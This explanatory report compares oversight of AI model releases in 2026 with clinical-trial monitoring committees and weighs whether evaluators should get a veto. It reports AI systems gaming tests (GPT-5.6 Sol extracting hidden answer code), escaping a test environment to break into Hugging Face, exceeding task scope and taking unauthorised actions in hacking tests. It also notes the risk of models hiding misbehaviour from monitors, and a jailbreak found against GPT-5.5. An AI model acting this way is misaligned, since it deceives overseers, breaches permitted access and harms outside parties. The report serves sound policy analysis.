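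METR had better terms for a broader study earlier in the year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence about how they control their AI agents. Each company chose which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR reported that none of them had editorial control. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

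AI evaluators can publish sooner than a monitoring committee, whose members usually keep the data confidential throughout the trial. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Evaluators can therefore put public pressure on a company directly, while AstraZeneca's committee could do so only through a government institute.

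AI evaluators rarely know more than the developer. A trial's sponsor normally has not seen the comparison of treatment groups behind its committee's advice, whereas an AI developer has trained the model, run its own tests and watched its staff use it. METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and incident reports. It also warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring, and that ruling this out would take deeper access to internal systems than a normal test before release provides. So the argument that a developer who overrides its evaluators is overruling better-informed people is weak for AI. The argument about incentives is as strong as it is for drug companies, because a developer earns money by releasing its model.

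### What developers did with the findings

In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. OpenAI released the final version although the institute could not properly test it.

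OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to the finding, but it alone decided that the change was enough. Repeating a six-hour search would probably have taken less time than the 18 days that the sponsor of ALLHAT spent getting a second opinion. The fix may well have worked, but only OpenAI and the testers it had hired could confirm that.

METR's main finding about GPT-5.6 Sol was that it cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The finding seems to have had little effect on the release, and OpenAI made the model public two weeks after METR's report. OpenAI did not override METR, though, because METR had not advised against release. METR concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest danger threshold for AI that can improve itself. It also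 found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it.

As far as the published accounts show, the evaluators in these two cases reported their findings but, unlike a monitoring committee, did not recommend release or delay. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often a developer overrides its evaluators' advice. Asking evaluators for a written recommendation would fix this with little extra work, and would be useful whether or not they ever get a veto.

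OpenAI's own staff prompted the two clearest delays of 2026. In August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. In September OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers, and Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, says the model failed to stay within the scope of its tasks. A company that stops itself is like a trial sponsor acting on its own safety data, which requires no committee. These delays do not show how OpenAI would respond if an outsider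 wanted to stop a release its own staff supported.

### Power inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, which external evaluators cannot do. It is a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to object in return for commitments.

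In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On such matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' interests.

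The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and met no resistance. It had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and treats it as encouraging. Nobody has published which models the committee delayed or why.

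The same review found reasons to doubt the committee's independence from the company. Its members are part-time directors with no publicly known staff to help with oversight. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026, although OpenAI had agreed that a second director would serve only the nonprofit by late October. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. Unlike a clinical trial monitoring committee, which sees the evidence but cannot stop the trial, OpenAI's committee can stop a release but may depend on the company to tell it about problems.

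OpenAI's committee holds a position closest to that of a British trial steering committee, which receives the monitoring committee's advice and often has the power to act on it. The memorandum does not require outside evaluators to report to OpenAI's committee. Without any new law, OpenAI could arrange for METR and the UK institute to send their findings and a recommendation directly to it. The committee would then have independent evidence, and the evaluators would be advising a body that can stop a release.

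A veto over release would not prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

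Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board reviewed models that crossed agreed capability thresholds before their first release or a later deployment, and that it had reviewed GPT-4. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Microsoft bypassed the board in 2022 when it quietly tested the model on Bing users in India. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

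Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the test. Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the board in a lawsuit in 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. If *The New Yorker* is right, the episode shows that a veto is weak when it rests on an agreement between companies. Microsoft had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could go ahead without the board's approval.

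Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, has binding authority over individual posts but no power over the release of Meta's AI models. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out its decisions on posts unless doing so could break the law. When the board recommends a change of policy, Meta must respond publicly but can refuse. A policy change could affect Meta's whole business, far more than a ruling on one post would. The board's power over posts resembles that of the trial committees that make the final decision on which reported heart attacks count.

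### Who can order a halt by law

The US has no law that requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process in which companies share models with the government 30 days before a wide release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The order bars mandatory federal licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took another route, using export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but these worked as a recall. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that the department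 had lifted them on 30 June.

The order reportedly came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give them information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same. If the reports are accurate, this case resembles the pembrolizumab trials, where evidence from advisers reached an agency that could issue an order. But the FDA must act on published grounds and explain its holds in writing. Anthropic seemed to want something similar. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

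The government also delayed a model without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied, and released the model widely on 9 July after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, which a White House official disputed, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic shut down two models and so had good reason to agree.

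The EU has a clearer legal power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Developers can still put a model on the market without the Commission's permission.

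Article 90 of the Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot itself stop the model, but it can alert the office without the developer's permission, a freedom that monitoring committees for drug trials generally lack.

The American states mostly require developers to publish and report. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face penalties. According to Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, the company wrote a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and this framework is weaker than its main safety policy. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the critical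 level. Any law of this type gives developers a reason to promise less if the state enforces only what they have promised.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit finding that a company had broken its own rules could embarrass the company and perhaps lead to penalties, but none of the three state laws requires anyone's approval before a model is released.

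Britain's testing of AI models remains voluntary. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this approach but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

| Body | Can it stop a release? | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|
| METR and the UK AI Security Institute | No | Voluntary arrangements with developers |
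| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, for OpenAI's models | Commitments to two attorneys general and an unpublished contract |
| Deployment Safety Board | In principle, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it | Agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No; binding only on individual posts | Meta's charter for the board |
| US Commerce Department | It can bar access by foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models | Export controls |
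| European Commission | It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | AI Act |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not by withholding approval | Laws on publishing, reporting and, in Illinois, audits |

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it.

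A perplexity limit would work somewhat like a trial's stopping boundary, because developers would agree on it before seeing the result. But a trial's boundary for harm is based on harm to participants, whereas perplexity measures a model's ability. Crossing the limit would show only that somebody needed to check the model's safeguards, not that the model was dangerous, so the proposal's value depends mostly on who checks them.

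OpenAI has faced this question under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it for hacking. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model on 3 September. The company set the threshold, determined that the model had crossed it and decided that its new safeguards were adequate. If every company did the same under the new proposal, they would share a limit but have no common standard for when a model could exceed it.

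Competitors could judge each other's safeguards, but they might gain from delaying a rival or trading favours. Outside evaluators would be better placed to do this, provided that the companies accepted their conclusions, which would in effect give the evaluators a veto at each limit.

### Arguments for and against a veto

Shakeel Hashim argued in *Transformer* against leaving the decision to developers, saying that testing is of limited use if evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them. Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister, told a reporter that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Even if both are right, an evaluator need not make the final decision. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, secureainow calls for the US Congress to make outside testing mandatory. A government could do so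 and still leave the decision with the company or give it to a regulator.

One argument against giving evaluators a veto is that they depend on developers for access. A company that feared a veto could choose a more lenient evaluator, give evaluators less time or stop inviting them. A trial sponsor would find it harder to avoid outside review, since FDA expects a monitoring committee in most trials with serious risks. METR supports working out how outside evaluation should function before adding the "friction" of formal oversight. Its cooperation with four rival companies might not have lasted if it could have blocked their products.

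Evaluators can also make mistakes. In July 2026 the UK institute ran 122 hacking tests, and in 10 of them agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. The institute found no resulting harm, but the agents had internet access and reduced safeguards. An evaluator that can block other people's models therefore also needs somebody to supervise its own tests.

Delay also causes harm. When Anthropic turned off its models in June, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access. Some may have been using the models to find and fix security flaws.

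### How far the comparison with trials holds

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares proposals to license advanced AI with the way FDA approves drugs. It finds a poor fit in several respects, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about its harms. The paper focuses more on a regulator's approval than on a committee's advice, but a committee's authority raises some of the same problems.

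The most serious problem is the lack of agreed stopping boundaries. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length, in hours of human work, of tasks the model completes about half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
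| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. If a veto had applied above, say, 50 hours, the choice of scoring method would have determined whether the release was blocked. A trial's monitoring committee also uses judgement, but it has a comparison group and a main outcome agreed on in advance.

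Some tests would make better boundaries. A developer and an evaluator could agree before testing that the developer will not release a model publicly if a team of experts can defeat its safeguards within a fixed number of hours. The evaluator would then repeat the test on the final version. With any limit above six hours, GPT-5.5 would have failed the first test, and OpenAI could have released it as soon as it passed a repeat test. This would not cover every danger, particularly a model that behaves well only during testing.

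The lack of consent makes the case for outside authority stronger for AI than for most drug trials. Participants in a trial can read a consent form, ask questions and leave. A hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk and cannot withdraw from it. The people in India who used GPT-4 through Bing reportedly did not know that they were part of a test. The public did not choose private evaluators such as METR either, so the lack of consent favours giving the decision to a government regulator, which is answerable to the public, over giving a private evaluator a veto.

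How easily a developer can undo a release also matters. Anthropic switched off its models the day it received the Commerce Department's order, much as ADAPT's investigators could tell people to stop taking their pills. It could do this because customers use those models on computers that the company controls or can cut off. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can copy and run it. Those developers can't recall every copy if they are later ordered to, and anyone with the weights can remove many of the safeguards.

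Suppose an evaluator warns against five releases, only one of which is dangerous, and the developer would ignore all five warnings. A veto is then better than advisory warnings if the harm from the dangerous release is more than four times the loss from blocking a safe one. If the company can switch the model off, the harm may stop soon after someone notices it, so a veto might not meet that condition. If the weights are published, the harm could continue for years, while a false alarm may delay a release by only a few weeks. A veto over the release of weights could therefore be justified even if the evaluator is often wrong.

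The combination suggested for drug trials (a pause, a written reply and notice to a regulator) would work fairly well for AI models in the EU, where the Commission can act on a warning. It would work less well in the US, where no federal agency has a power designed to stop an unsafe model. The export controls that Commerce used in June concern who may have access to a model more than whether it is safe. This strengthens the case for binding advice in the US.

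On balance, a general veto for evaluators would be premature while their measurements vary so much and developers choose who tests their models. A narrower veto is easier to defend. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model near the most dangerous level of ability, an evaluator it did not choose should be able to hold the release until the safeguards pass an agreed test, subject to appeal to an arbitrator. For models the developer can switch off, it would probably be enough to pause the release until the evaluator has tested the final version and the company has publicly answered any objections. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already impose that pause on OpenAI.
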